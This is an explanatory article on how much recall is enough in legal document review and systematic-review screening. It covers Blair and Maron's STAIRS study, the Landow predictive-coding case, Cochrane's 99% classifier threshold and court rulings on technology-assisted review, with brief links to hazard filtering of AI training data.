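# How much recall is enough: targets and validation in legal document review and systematic-review screening, and their use for hazard filtering

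## What recall measures, and why lawyers and medical reviewers need it

Recall is the share of the relevant documents in a collection that a search or review finds. The measure comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents, and it matters most when someone needs every relevant document. Lawyers use software to pick evidence out of millions of emails and files, and medical reviewers use it to pick studies out of thousands of abstracts. In both professions, the software can set aside documents that no human then reads, so both have had to decide what share of the relevant documents they must find, when they may stop looking and how to prove the result to others.

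A hazard filter removes text on dangerous subjects from AI training data, using a keyword list, a classifier (software that sorts documents into classes) or both. Its developer faces the same question as lawyers and medical reviewers, because the filter sorts far more text than anyone can read and the hazardous documents it misses stay in the data unnoticed.

### Two searches that have to be complete

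In an American civil lawsuit, either side may serve the other with a request for production. The recipient must search its records and hand over the documents that fall within the request, which lawyers call responsive documents. When the records are electronic, this work is called e-discovery. *Systematic Review is e-Discovery in Doctor's Clothing* (Lease, Cormack and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual process. The parties negotiate the wording of the requests, or a court rules on it. The responding party collects a broad set of possibly relevant files from its systems, and its lawyers read them to find the responsive ones. The lawyers then check those for privilege (the protection of confidential communications between lawyer and client) and produce the ones that are not privileged.

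Reading is the most expensive part of producing electronic documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) cites a RAND survey that put review and classification at about 73% of the cost, and a Kansas case in which 322,524 documents led to a bill of $791,700.

A systematic review answers a clinical question using all the available studies, often by pooling their results statistically in a meta-analysis. The reviewers write a Boolean query, a set of keywords joined by AND, OR and NOT, and run it on databases of published research. They then screen the results by checking titles and abstracts, and afterwards full texts, against the review's inclusion criteria. Screening may start with several thousand citations and leaves at most a few hundred.

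Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, treat legal document review and systematic-review screening as two applications of one task, in which people retrieve and read documents until they have seen substantially all the relevant ones. Completeness is a concern in litigation because a litigant searches on behalf of its adversary and may have little incentive to search well. A meta-analysis needs it because its conclusions are valid only if the selection of studies is reasonably complete and free of the researchers' own bias. A good average across searches doesn't help much in either field, since a lawyer whose search failed gains nothing from the tool's success in other cases.

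Lease and colleagues noted several differences between legal and medical review. A legal review typically involves orders of magnitude more documents. Courts help decide how much searching is enough, whereas systematic reviewers follow professional guidelines that carry no legal liability. As of 2016, lawyers were beginning to concede that finding every relevant document was infeasible, while medical reviewers still seemed to think it possible. Lease and colleagues suspected that medical reviewers were confident partly because they often adjusted the query until it returned few enough citations to read them all, so relevant studies were lost at the query stage instead of during screening.

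### The measures, on one invented collection

Suppose a collection holds 1,000,000 documents, of which 20,000 are relevant. A review selects 50,000 documents, and 16,000 of those are relevant.

| | Relevant | Not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | 16,000 | 34,000 | 50,000 |
| Discarded | 4,000 | 946,000 | 950,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 16,000 out of 20,000, or 80%. Medical reviewers call the same quantity sensitivity. Precision, the share of the selected documents that are relevant, is 16,000 out of 50,000, or 32%. Prevalence, which lawyers also call richness, is the share of the whole collection that is relevant, here 2%. It does not depend on the quality of the review. The review sets aside the other 950,000 documents, usually unread, in the discard pile, which lawyers call the null set. Elusion is the share of the discard pile that is relevant,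 here 4,000 out of 950,000, or about 0.42%.

Raising recall tends to lower precision. Selecting all million documents would give perfect recall at 2% precision, while selecting only the few most obvious ones would give high precision but low recall. Accuracy doesn't help when relevant documents are this rare. The review in the table sorts 96.2% of documents correctly (962,000), but rejecting every document would score 98%.

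Elusion is the easiest of these figures to misread. A rate of 0.42% sounds like a review that missed next to nothing, yet this one missed a fifth of what it was looking for. Ahmadia and colleagues warn against reading an elusion of 3% as a recall of 97%, since elusion is a share of the discard pile and recall a share of the relevant documents. The two connect through prevalence:

recall = 1 − (elusion × share of the collection discarded) ÷ prevalence

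For the invented collection, recall is 1 − (0.0042 × 0.95) ÷ 0.02, or 0.80. If the discard pile stayed the same, with its 4,000 relevant documents, but the whole collection had held only 5,000 relevant documents, elusion would still be 0.42% and recall would fall to 20%.

A real review team can check precision by reading the documents it selected, but it does not know how many relevant documents the whole collection contains (the 20,000 in the example). In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, Grossman and Cormack (2021) argue that recall can only be estimated, typically with large margins of error, and that it rests on the "convenient fiction" that every document either is or is not relevant.

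They also object to measuring recall over only part of the process. Lawyers often cull a collection by keyword before the review software runs, and people check the software's selection afterwards. If the keywords keep 70% of the relevant documents, the software keeps 80% of the relevant documents that reach it, and the human reviewers keep 75% of those that reach them, then end-to-end recall, the recall of the whole process, is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75, or 42%. If the million documents in the example were what remained after such a keyword cull, the review's 80% recall would be an end-to-end recall of 56%.

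### What a defence team believed it had found

A poor search and a good one can look the same to the person who ran them. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) is the classic demonstration. The study used the files for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit, just under 40,000 documents (about 350,000 pages), held in an IBM keyword-search system called STAIRS. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Paralegals who knew the case turned the requests into queries, and the lawyers graded each retrieved document as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant. The lawyers could ask for further searches as often as they liked. They had stipulated that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents on every request, and a search ended only when the lawyer concerned stated in writing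 that he or she was satisfied.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. For most requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so a random sample of all the unretrieved documents would have had to be unmanageably large. Instead, they sampled parts of the unretrieved files that they expected to contain many relevant documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that they came from outside their own search results.

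Precision averaged 79% and recall 20% over the 40 requests for which Blair and Maron calculated both. Recall ranged from 2.8% to 78.7% and exceeded 75% for only one request. Each recall figure is an upper limit because the samples covered only part of the files, and Blair and Maron acknowledged that they might not have found even half of the relevant documents the searches missed.

The searches missed relevant documents because the people who wrote them used different words from the queries. One request concerned an accident, and the queries combined that word with some proper names. Writers of relevant documents called it an "event", a "situation" or a "problem", and the minutes of one meeting referred only to why everyone was there. People who were critical wrote "accident", while people who had been involved, and were perhaps to blame, preferred "unfortunate situation". Searching for "accident"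 therefore selected documents partly by their writers' point of view, a bias that a recall percentage does not show. On another request, Blair and Maron traced one device through five different names and stopped for lack of time after more than forty hours online.

Narrowing the queries lowered recall further. Some single terms returned over 10,000 documents, so the searchers required several terms at once. Such a query finds a relevant document only if the searcher thinks of each term and the document contains each term. A five-term query therefore has ten conditions. If each holds independently with probability 0.7, the query finds 0.7¹⁰, or less than 3%, of the relevant documents.

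Nobody noticed the missed documents because the lawyers saw only what the system retrieved, and roughly four in five of those documents were relevant. The paralegals' role did not clearly explain the low recall. When the lawyers searched for themselves on five of the requests, average recall went from 10.7% to 15.2%, a difference too small to be statistically significant on so few cases.

The 20% figure comes from one lawsuit and one keyword system of the 1980s, and shouldn't be applied to other searches. People searching by hand have done far better. Cormack and Grossman describe a University of Waterloo team that spent an average of 2.1 hours on each of 50 topics at TREC, a long-running American programme for testing retrieval methods, and reached an average recall of 80% per topic. (Pooled over all topics, recall was 66%, or 3,058 of 4,611 documents, so it matters which average is quoted.)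 But the lawsuit does show that experienced people can greatly overestimate recall. They knew the case and had every reason to want the documents, yet they believed they had found 75% when they had found 20%. Neither their confidence nor the search's precision was a guide to its recall. Someone had to check the documents the search hadn't retrieved, which took six months and almost half a million dollars.

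### From keywords to ranked lists

People searching with STAIRS had to guess the right words. The software that reached the legal market in the 2010s works from examples instead. Technology-assisted review (TAR) is document review in which people train or instruct software, and the software's output determines which documents they read or produce.

In the older workflow, TAR 1.0, people train the software once and then let it classify. Reviewers label a training set of documents as responsive or not, and the software builds a model of the language that separates the two. Reviewers also label a randomly drawn control set, which is kept out of the training. The team compares the model's predictions with the control set labels and adds training documents until the results are acceptable. It then freezes the model, scores the whole collection and picks a cut-off. People review the documents above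 the cut-off and discard the rest. Ahmadia and colleagues note that a team that keeps consulting the control set while tuning the model can no longer treat that set as an unbiased test, and should draw a fresh sample at the end.

TAR 2.0, or continuous active learning, no longer separates training from review. Cormack and Grossman's version starts from a single relevant document, which may be just a description of the topic. The software adds 100 random documents, provisionally labelled as not relevant, and trains a classifier on the full set. (At a prevalence of 2%, about 98 of the 100 labels will be right.) It then removes the random documents and selects the highest-scoring unread document for review. A person labels it, the software adds it to the training set, and the cycle repeats with batches that grow by about a tenth each time. The latest model therefore always determines the order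 of the list, with the documents most likely to be relevant at the top.

In Cormack and Grossman's simulations, this method generally reached a given level of recall with less reading than the train-once methods. However, they had developed the method themselves, and such simulations commonly assume that the reviewer never makes a mistake, which makes the test easier. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues wrote in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval* (2018) that they knew of no controlled test of such methods from start to finish with human subjects. Cormack and Grossman also point out in *Scalability of Continuous Active Learning for Reliable High-Recall Text Classification* (2016) that the labelling effort grows with the number of relevant documents, which confines the method to rare classes with high stakes, such as legal evidence or security threats.

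The newest workflow replaces the labelled examples with a prompt. A lawyer describes in ordinary language what counts as responsive, and a large language model classifies each document against the description, often with a short rationale and citations. Ahmadia and colleagues divide the work into three phases. Experts revise the prompt on a small, varied sample until the model's answers match their own, then test it on a random sample of the target collection, and then run it on the whole collection. About 1,000 documents are usually enough for the test if relevant ones are common enough. This process is close to TAR 1.0 with a different classifier. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a recall of 96% for such a system against about 55% for human reviewers, but the figures come from a paper published by Relativity, which sells review software and employs three of the Ahmadia article's five authors.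 They also caution that a model's stated rationale may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that reading rationales cannot replace sampling.

Medical reviewers have mostly adopted ranked screening, in which software orders the citations by likely relevance and updates the order as the reviewers make decisions, much as in TAR 2.0. In *Reducing Systematic Review Workload*, Miwa (2014) tested active learning on reviews in both clinical medicine and public health, comparing two ways of choosing the next citation, by taking either the one the model is most certain about or the one it is least certain about. A team that reads every abstract its query returned leaves unread only the studies the query missed. If the team stops partway down a ranked list, it also leaves some of the returned abstracts unread, which puts it in the same position as the lawyers.

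Ranking determines which documents reviewers read next, but not when they should stop. The last step of Cormack and Grossman's procedure is to repeat the cycle until the reviewers have seen "a sufficient number of relevant documents", but the procedure doesn't specify that number.

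## The case for a recall target fixed in advance

The simplest way to settle how much recall is enough is to agree on a number before the search begins. The two sides of a lawsuit, or the team conducting a systematic review, decide that the search must find, say, 80% of the relevant documents, and they stop when they estimate from a sample that it has reached that target.

The best reason to agree on a recall target early is that nobody yet knows whom it will favour. Once a search has run, the party paying for it wants to stop and the party receiving the documents wants more. Without an agreed measure of success, they may fight over the search method. A *Report and Recommendation* in an American antitrust case about polyurethane foam chemicals addresses such a dispute. The plaintiffs asked the court to impose particular search terms and TAR methods on BASF, Dow and three other manufacturers,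 which then sought a protective order. If the parties had agreed on a recall target and a way to check it, the plaintiffs would have had less reason to care how the manufacturers searched.

An agreed target also lets a team estimate from the first few batches how much reading it will have to pay for. And it lets people compare different reviews or software tools, because almost any tool saves a lot of reading if nobody counts what it misses.

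### How lawyers came to 75% to 80%

The figure of 75% is older than TAR. The defence lawyers in the STAIRS study stipulated that share for their own case, and Blair and Maron report that the lawyers regarded the whole 75% as essential to the defence. The figure reached the courts in 2012, in *Global Aerospace v. Landow Aviation*, a Virginia case about three aircraft hangars that collapsed in a snowstorm in 2010. The owners of the damaged aircraft, or their insurers, sued the Landow companies, which had built and owned the hangars. Landow held about 250 gigabytes of reviewable files, possibly more than two million documents, and wanted to search them by predictive coding, as lawyers then usually called TAR. The other parties would not consent, so Landow asked the court for permission.

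Landow Aviation's *Memorandum in Support of Motion for Protective Order* compared three ways of finding the relevant documents:

| Method | Average recall | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| People reading every document | 59.3% | 31.7% |
| Keyword search | 20% | 79% |
| Predictive coding | 76.7% | 84.5% |

The keyword figures come from Blair and Maron, and the other two rows come from Grossman and Cormack's 2011 analysis of results from a 2009 TREC exercise. None came from Landow's own documents. Landow argued briefly that 75% should be acceptable because manual review finds 59.3% on average. Its target was also just below the 76.7% average for predictive coding in the TREC exercise.

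The memorandum also set out how Landow would check whether it had met the target. Landow would draw random samples from both the selected and the discarded documents, and its lawyers would read them and calculate recall. If recall fell below 75%, the predictive coding would continue. Opposing counsel could inspect the training documents and both samples, except for privileged documents and sensitive but irrelevant ones, and could take any disagreement to the judge.

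What followed is the best-known precedent for the convention. People often describe it as a court approving 75% recall, but one party proposed that figure and the judge's order doesn't include it. The order, reproduced in K&L Gates' *Virginia State Court Judge Allows Defendants to Use Predictive Coding*, allows Landow to use the technique and leaves the other parties free to challenge the completeness of the production. According to Jones Day's *Predictive Coding*, written by the lawyer who argued against the motion, Landow's counsel told the judge he didn't "even have to approve of any parameters" and promised to do better than "the 75 or 80 percent range". *The Implications of Rule 26(g) on the Use of Technology-Assisted Review* (Schieneman and Gricks, 2013), written by Landow's lawyer, Thomas Gricks, and a consultant on the case, says the court accepted the 75% standard. The order's wording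 supports Jones Day's account.

### What 81% recall meant in practice

The lawyers trained the software on 5,000 documents from a collection of 1.3 million, and it selected about 173,000. According to ABA Journal's *Is predictive coding better than lawyers at document review?*, they then read a sample of about 400 selected documents, of which about 80% were relevant, and a sample of the discarded ones, of which about 2.9% were possibly relevant. Those two percentages are enough to reconstruct the result:

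- relevant documents found: 173,000 × 0.80 = 138,400
- relevant documents missed: 1,127,000 × 0.029 = about 32,700
- estimated recall: 138,400 ÷ (138,400 + 32,700) = 81%

Press reports put the number of missed documents at more than 31,000, and the Wall Street Journal's law blog asked what would happen if the decisive evidence was among them. CloudNine's *Is 31,000 Missed Relevant Documents an Acceptable Outcome?* answered that manual review might have missed more than 62,000. If the recall figures in Landow's memorandum had applied to this collection, manual review would have missed about 70,000 of the roughly 171,000 relevant documents, and keyword search about 137,000.

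The comparison with keyword search is the weaker of the two because it rests on the STAIRS result alone. Landow tried some keywords on the files of three employees and reported, for example, that 85% of the documents containing "inspection" and 53% of those containing "column" came from the set it had roughly classed as irrelevant. Those figures suggest that keywords would have poor precision, but they don't show how many relevant documents the keywords would have missed.

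The 81% also measures recall only among the documents that remained when predictive coding started. Legal IT Insider's *Ediscovery* reports that a contractor had already reduced the data from eight terabytes to 27 gigabytes. Much of the removed data, such as duplicates and system files, was harmless to lose, but the calculation leaves out any relevant documents removed with it.

The target seems to have ended the dispute. The opposing lawyers raised no further objection once they had the results, and in December 2012 the court let the production stand, though at least one of the original objectors, Jones Day's client, had settled by then. Similar numbers soon appeared elsewhere. Slides by the e-Discovery Team (2015) describe a review of over 1.5 million documents, to be finished in fourteen days, with the entry "80% Recall Demanded", and an order in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation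 later mentioned a range of 70% to 80%. But high recall doesn't always prevent a dispute. In *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems, Inc*, the company stopped producing documents from its TAR process at 85% recall, and the other side still asked the court to compel production.

### How medical reviewers came to 95%

The usual figure in medicine, 95%, comes from a way of scoring software. In 2006 Cohen and colleagues tested a classifier on 15 reviews of how well different classes of drugs work. *A semi-supervised approach using label propagation to support citation screening* describes the classifier as one that looks for a boundary between relevant and irrelevant citations, using the words of each record, its publication type and its subject headings. To measure how much reading such a tool saves, Cohen and colleagues used "work saved over sampling", with recall held at 95%:

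work saved over sampling at 95% recall = (true negatives + false negatives) ÷ N − 0.05

True negatives are the irrelevant citations that the software sets aside, false negatives are the relevant ones it sets aside, and N is the total number of citations. The fraction is the share of the collection that nobody has to read. The formula subtracts 0.05 because a person could save that much reading without any software. Someone who reads a random 95% of the citations will find, on average, 95% of the relevant ones.

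Suppose a search returns 4,000 citations, of which 300 are relevant. The software ranks them, and the reviewers have found 285 of the 300 (95%) after reading the first 1,600. The 2,400 unread citations are 2,385 true negatives and 15 false negatives. Reviewers reading in random order would expect to leave only 5% unread at the same recall, so the work saved over sampling is 2,400 ÷ 4,000 − 0.05, or 0.55. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* puts the average at one minute and $1.50 per citation screened, so leaving 2,400 unread saves $3,600 and 40 hours of one reviewer's time.

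Holding recall constant makes workload reductions comparable. *Supporting systematic reviews using LDA-based document representations* mentions one system that reduced reviewers' workload by 58.2% and another that reduced the number of articles to read by 6% to 30% at 95% recall. It gives no recall figure for the first system, so the larger reduction doesn't show that it is the better system.

The formula does not depend on 95%, though. At 90% recall the last term would be 0.10, and the measure would work just as well. Using 95% as a target for a new review is also different from using it to measure performance. Researchers calculate work saved over sampling on finished reviews, where people have already labelled every citation, so they can see exactly where the ranked list passes 95%. A team screening new citations has no such labels and cannot see that point. The London School of Hygiene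 & Tropical Medicine's seminar notice *Stopping criteria for the responsible use of AI-assisted screening for systematic reviews* points out that stopping early therefore always carries a risk of missing eligible studies.

### Cochrane's 99%, and the guidance on AI

Cochrane, an international publisher of systematic reviews of health care, set a higher recall target for one of its own tools. Many of its reviews include only randomised controlled trials, studies that assign patients to treatments by chance. The Cochrane RCT Classifier uses a record's title and abstract to predict whether it reports such a trial, so that reviewers can skip the records that don't.

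*Machine learning reduced workload with minimal risk of missing studies* describes how developers set the threshold for a classifier that identifies trials. They trained it on 280,620 records, then used a separate set of 49,025 labelled records, including 1,587 trials, to find the cut-off score that would give 99% recall. Precision at that cut-off was 8%, or about one real trial for every dozen records checked. They then tested the classifier on 44,007 trials already included in Cochrane reviews. It recognised 43,783 (99.5%) and missed 224, and it was more likely to miss older records.

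A 2025 comparison, *Combining search filters for randomized controlled trials with the Cochrane RCT Classifier*, found that the classifier had a recall of 99.64%. The search filters that reviewers otherwise use to identify trials had a recall of 98.46% in one database and 98.28% in another, but reviewers using the classifier had 34% more references to screen on average. The classifier missed four trials, none of which used any term for the study design in its title or abstract.

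A recall target of 99% makes sense for this tool because its errors add to all the later ones. A trial that the classifier rejects never reaches the people who judge whether it fits the review. If they and their screening software then find 95% of the relevant trials that reach them, recall over the two stages is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 94%. The task is also unusually suited to a fixed threshold because the definition of a randomised trial stays the same from review to review, while the criteria for relevance change. Developers can therefore calibrate the classifier once, on thousands of known examples.

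For that wider task, the bodies that oversee evidence synthesis (the general name for systematic reviews and similar work) were still looking for a recall figure in 2025. *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out the joint position of Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. The four organisations call for human oversight of AI, and for full reporting whenever it makes or suggests a judgement. A New York Medical College library summary of the statement, *AI Use in Evidence Synthesis*, adds that review authors are responsible for their decision to use AI and must show that it will not compromise the work. How much recall would be enough to show this is a separate question.

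A report on Cochrane's methods work also lists "exploring acceptable AI accuracy standards to inform benchmarks" among its research activities. *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI* (Flemyng, 2025), published in July 2025 by Cochrane's head of editorial policy, reports a survey of 92 people with an interest in the subject. The survey was done because how correct a synthesis should aim to be when it uses AI is "an area of uncertainty". The LSHTM notice likewise reports that reviewers have not reached a common understanding of how to save work while keeping their standards, and it describes new guidance on AI screening in Cochrane's handbook only as possible. So 95% is a common figure in research on screening software, but the field has not agreed on it as a standard.

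### Why lawyers accept less than medical reviewers

American discovery rules require a search to be reasonable and proportionate. A court weighs the cost of finding more documents against their likely benefit, considering the money at stake and the importance of the issues. Schieneman and Gricks write that recall is sufficient once the burden of retrieving more documents exceeds their benefit. In a collection like Landow's, each additional percentage point of recall means finding about 1,700 more relevant documents in a discard pile where roughly one document in 35 is relevant.

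Litigants also have other evidence. The parties in the hangar case had about 55,000 pages of Landow's paper records, including photographs and technical drawings, and could question witnesses. Several emails often record the same fact, too. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), written from the producing party's point of view, argues that a well-trained model with 80% recall is very unlikely to miss any important fact. If three documents record a fact and a search has an independent 80% chance of finding each, it misses all three less than 1% of the time. But the chances are often not independent. The STAIRS searches for "accident", for example, tended to miss all the documents from people who avoided the word.

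A systematic review has much less evidence to rely on. *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews* reports that a review typically includes a few dozen studies at most. Its conclusion may be a single average over them, so one missing study can change it. Suppose there are ten equally large trials. Eight find that a drug helps 10 patients in every 100, and two find no effect, so the true average is 8 in 100. A search with 80% recall that misses the two trials with no effect gives an average of 10, which overstates the benefit by a quarter. If it misses two of the positive trials instead, the average is 7.5. The size of the error depends on which trials are missing, and a tool that tends to miss a certain kind of study, such as older ones, can bias the average in one direction. A higher recall target limits the error but doesn't remove the bias, and separate tests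 are needed to show whether 95% is high enough to protect a review's conclusions.

Scale explains part of the gap between the professions, and the gap narrows in the largest medical reviews. According to *Using text mining for study identification in systematic reviews*, four of the 31 reviews that Cochrane published in March 2014 had more than 10,000 items to screen, and one review elsewhere had over a million. At a minute each, a million abstracts would take nearly 17,000 hours, not far below the 20,000 hours that Landow told the court it could not reasonably spend. A team with that many abstracts has to weigh the work of screening against its benefit, as lawyers do.

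### What the numbers leave out

Neither 75% nor 95% came from a study of how much relevant material a lawsuit or a review can safely miss. The 75% figure in Landow came from the average performance of human reviewers in one exercise, where their recall ranged from 25% to 80%. If the test is whether a method clearly beats the alternatives, the target should rise as the alternatives improve. Relativity has claimed 96% recall for a language model, so it can hardly call 75% ambitious. A permanent target would tie later reviews to what people and software achieved in 2009.

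Another weakness of a recall target is that it doesn't specify how certain the estimate must be. Landow's lawyers reported 81% recall, and the published accounts give no margin of error. If their sample of discarded documents was about as large as their other sample, around 400, an elusion of 2.9% would rest on about 12 relevant documents. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate would then be 1.6% to 5.2%, which corresponds to a recall of between 70% and 89%. The review might therefore have missed its 75% target while appearing to beat it comfortably. A sample of 1,500, the typical size in the e-Discovery Team's slides, would have narrowed the recall range to about 76% to 85%, just above the target. Even these ranges are too narrow, because they treat the number of relevant documents found as exact and assume that the lawyers judged every sampled document correctly. The slides recommend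 calculating a high and a low figure for recall from the sample, and a target is much more informative when the low figure has to pass it.

Judges have also doubted that anyone can choose the right number so early. Andrew Peck, the magistrate judge who wrote the first opinion approving computer-assisted review in 2012, thought a court was unlikely to be able to set a stopping point until the software had been trained and its results checked. Only then can the parties see where the ranked list drops from highly relevant documents to marginal ones. He would reject a cut-off that left behind "a tremendous number of highly responsive documents", whatever its recall. Gricks came to a similar view of the number he had proposed, writing with Schieneman in 2013 that no level of recall will satisfy the rules in every case. They pointed to a federal court that had let a search stand although, on their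 calculation, it found at most 60.8% of the relevant documents.

These are good reasons not to treat a target as proof that a review was adequate, but they don't show that reviewers would do better without one. When a field has no shared figure, each team chooses its own. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments* notes the "lack of consensus on an acceptable loss of sensitivity" and measures its algorithms against a threshold its authors set themselves. A customary figure makes such a choice easier for readers to judge, and a team that accepts lower recall has to explain why.

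A target also obliges someone to measure recall if it is tied to a sample. The STAIRS lawyers had a target of 75% but did not measure their recall. Landow proposed the same target and included a sample of the discarded documents to check it. As Landow pointed out in its memorandum, nobody had ever required such a sample of lawyers who read documents one by one. The estimate of 31,000 missed documents comes from that sample. A manual review would probably have missed more, and neither side would have had an estimate of how many.

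## The case for judging the whole review process

Most American judges have declined to set a recall figure. When one side complains that the other searched badly, the judge asks whether the search was reasonable and whether more searching would be worth its cost. Recall is part of the evidence, along with how the party chose the files, how it trained or instructed the software, and what people found when they checked the results.

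### What the rules require

The standard comes from two parts of Rule 26 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Rule 26(b)(1) lets a party demand only material that is relevant to a claim or defence, not privileged, and "proportional to the needs of the case". To decide what is proportional, a judge considers the importance of the issues, the amount of money in dispute, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the documents would help to resolve the case, and whether the burden of finding them outweighs the likely benefit.

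Under Rule 26(g), the answering party's lawyer must sign the response. By signing, the lawyer certifies that the response follows the rules and is not unreasonable given the needs of the case. As ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* explains, the lawyer also certifies that a reasonable inquiry supports the response. The lawyer doesn't have to have read every document. A judge must sanction a certification that breaks the rule without substantial justification.

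Whether a given recall is adequate depends on the lawsuit. Suppose a review has reached an estimated recall of 70%, and raising it to 80% would cost another $150,000. A judge would probably refuse to order the extra work in a $200,000 dispute, but would probably order it if $500 million were at stake and the missing documents could decide the case.

Neither rule defines a successful search, and Ahmadia and colleagues observe that federal courts have seldom done so. They cite a 2024 order in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, in which a California federal court required disclosure of recall and prevalence but declined to specify a percentage for either. Another 2024 order, in litigation over social media and adolescents, required each party to take "reasonable steps to validate its review process" without specifying the steps.

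### The argument against one number for every case

Ahmadia and colleagues call it a misconception that a review is complete once recall reaches 75% or 80%. Their main reason is proportionality. A patent case that depends on core technical documents may justify a higher target than a routine employment dispute.

They also argue that recall leaves out much of what makes a review good or bad. A review with 95% recall and 10% precision finds nearly every responsive document, but it also selects nine irrelevant documents for each responsive one. The producing party may have to check all of them for privilege, and the other side may have to read them. Finally, they object that recall is hard to measure.

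Advocates of judging the whole process would have the parties agree before the review on what counts as finished, then judge the result on two kinds of evidence. The first is estimates of recall, precision and elusion, with their margins of error. The second is the findings of people who read a sample of the discarded documents and look for patterns in what the software missed. Two reviews could have the same 80% recall, yet one might miss a scattering of near-duplicates while the other misses almost everything written by a manager who used a private name for the project. Someone reading the discarded documents could notice that difference.

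The difficulty of measuring recall is the weakest of these objections. An uncertain estimate is just as uncertain when a judge treats it as one factor among several. Ahmadia and colleagues also reject a universal target, but they would have each legal team first decide, before a review, which recall and precision targets suit the case. Landow's proposal of 75% for its own documents, with a sample to check it, would fit their advice quite well.

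Relativity employs three of the article's five authors and makes the software at issue in the most important recent ruling. A flexible standard is convenient for a company whose customers have to defend their reviews in court. However, the article's recommendations also include writing a validation plan before the review starts and testing the finished review on a sample, which is more than the rules expressly require.

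### How judges came to accept the software

Peck's 2012 opinion came in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a gender discrimination case. According to Smith's *Eighteen Rulings on TAR and Predictive Coding You Need to Know*, Peck had told the parties to submit proposals for a search protocol that included predictive coding. The parties still disagreed about the details, and he adopted the defendants' version. It called for seven rounds of training and set out what would happen if the parties disagreed about whether seven were enough.

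Peck held that computer-assisted review was acceptable "in appropriate cases", and that lawyers using it must design a suitable process, test its quality and keep its cost in proportion. He was careful not to endorse any product or approve the same protocol for other lawsuits. Ahmadia and colleagues point out that he relied on the safeguards around the software when he approved its use. He did not have to decide how accurate the software was, because the parties would find that out during the review.

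Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, the parties had already agreed on a TAR protocol, but Peck wrote an opinion anyway because e-discovery lawyers were so interested in the subject. He declared it "black letter law", or settled law, that courts will let a producing party use TAR if it wants to. He also warned against holding TAR to a higher standard than keyword search or manual review, because lawyers would go back to those methods if they expected to spend more arguing about TAR than it would save them. He left open how much of the training material a party has to show its opponent.

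The United States Tax Court rejected a complaint about the results of a document review in *Dynamo Holdings v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2016). The tax authority had run a keyword search, found that 1,353 of the 1,645 documents containing its terms were missing from the production, and asked the court to compel the taxpayers to hand them over. Judge Ronald Buch wrote that the request rested on the myths that human review is the gold standard and that a response to a discovery request must be perfect. The number of keyword hits also couldn't establish that the production was inadequate, since a document can contain a search term and be irrelevant to the request.

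In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), the plaintiff wanted the city to use TAR to find the documents she had requested. The city preferred keyword search because of TAR's cost and because it doubted that the two sides could cooperate on the training documents. Peck agreed with the plaintiff that TAR is generally cheaper and better than keyword search, but he refused to impose it. He relied on a principle from the Sedona Conference, a legal research body, that the responding party is best placed to choose how to search its own records. If the plaintiff later showed deficiencies in the production, the city might have to search again.

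*Hyles* shows a drawback of the process standard. A party may choose any reasonable method, even one the judge considers inferior, and nobody has to show beforehand that it will find enough relevant documents. The judge steps in afterwards if someone can prove that the method failed.

Courts elsewhere approved TAR at about the same time. Smith lists the first approvals as *Irish Bank Resolution Corporation v. Quinn* in Ireland (March 2015), *Pyrrho Investments v. MWB Property* in England (February 2016) and *McConnell Dowell Constructors v. Santam* in Australia (December 2016).

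### How a failed search comes to light

An opposing party can sometimes use a review's own validation results to prove that the review was deficient. Ahmadia and colleagues cite *In re Domestic Airline Travel Antitrust Litigation* (2018) as a case in which validation metrics exposed significant deficiencies in one party's review. Smith groups the case with disputes in which the receiving party identified the problem. A producing party therefore has a reason to keep its validation results to itself.

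*City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt*, decided a month earlier, concerned whether a party had to make those measurements at all. The parties had agreed to search by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the discard pile, while the defendants thought the plaintiffs should have to identify gaps in the production. Judge Iain Johnston ordered the sample, at a 95% confidence level with a margin of error of two percentage points, and the production of any responsive documents found in it. A sample of about 2,400 documents is enough for that margin, whatever the true rate. The defendants had argued that sampling would be burdensome but offered no evidence of its cost.

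Johnston also said that lawyers had commonly sampled discarded documents before TAR existed. That partly answers Peck's worry in *Rio Tinto*. If judges call for a sample whichever method a party uses, as the *Broiler Chicken* protocol did for both TAR and manual review, they don't discourage anyone from choosing TAR.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

In the summer of 2026, the judge in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* refused a similar request about a review by a language model. The case is an antitrust lawsuit in which subscribers to LinkedIn's premium services accuse the company of monopolising professional social networking. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026), now a lawyer in private practice, describes the ruling as the first by a federal court to accept generative AI for final decisions on responsiveness.

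On 15 May, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs 25 search strings, which it would run on the files of 19 custodians (the people whose records it was searching). It disclosed that it would then use Relativity aiR, a prompt-based review tool, to filter out non-responsive documents. The review population was 204,444 documents.

The plaintiffs asked for more information on 23 May. LinkedIn told them that it had used no training set, that the tool would make the final decisions on responsiveness, and that people would check samples from each category of those decisions. The plaintiffs then asked the court to forbid the keyword cull, to order LinkedIn to run the tool on all the custodians' files, and to order it to disclose elusion estimates, the document error rate and the number of people checking the tool's work. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all three requests in an order signed on 30 June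 and docketed the next day.

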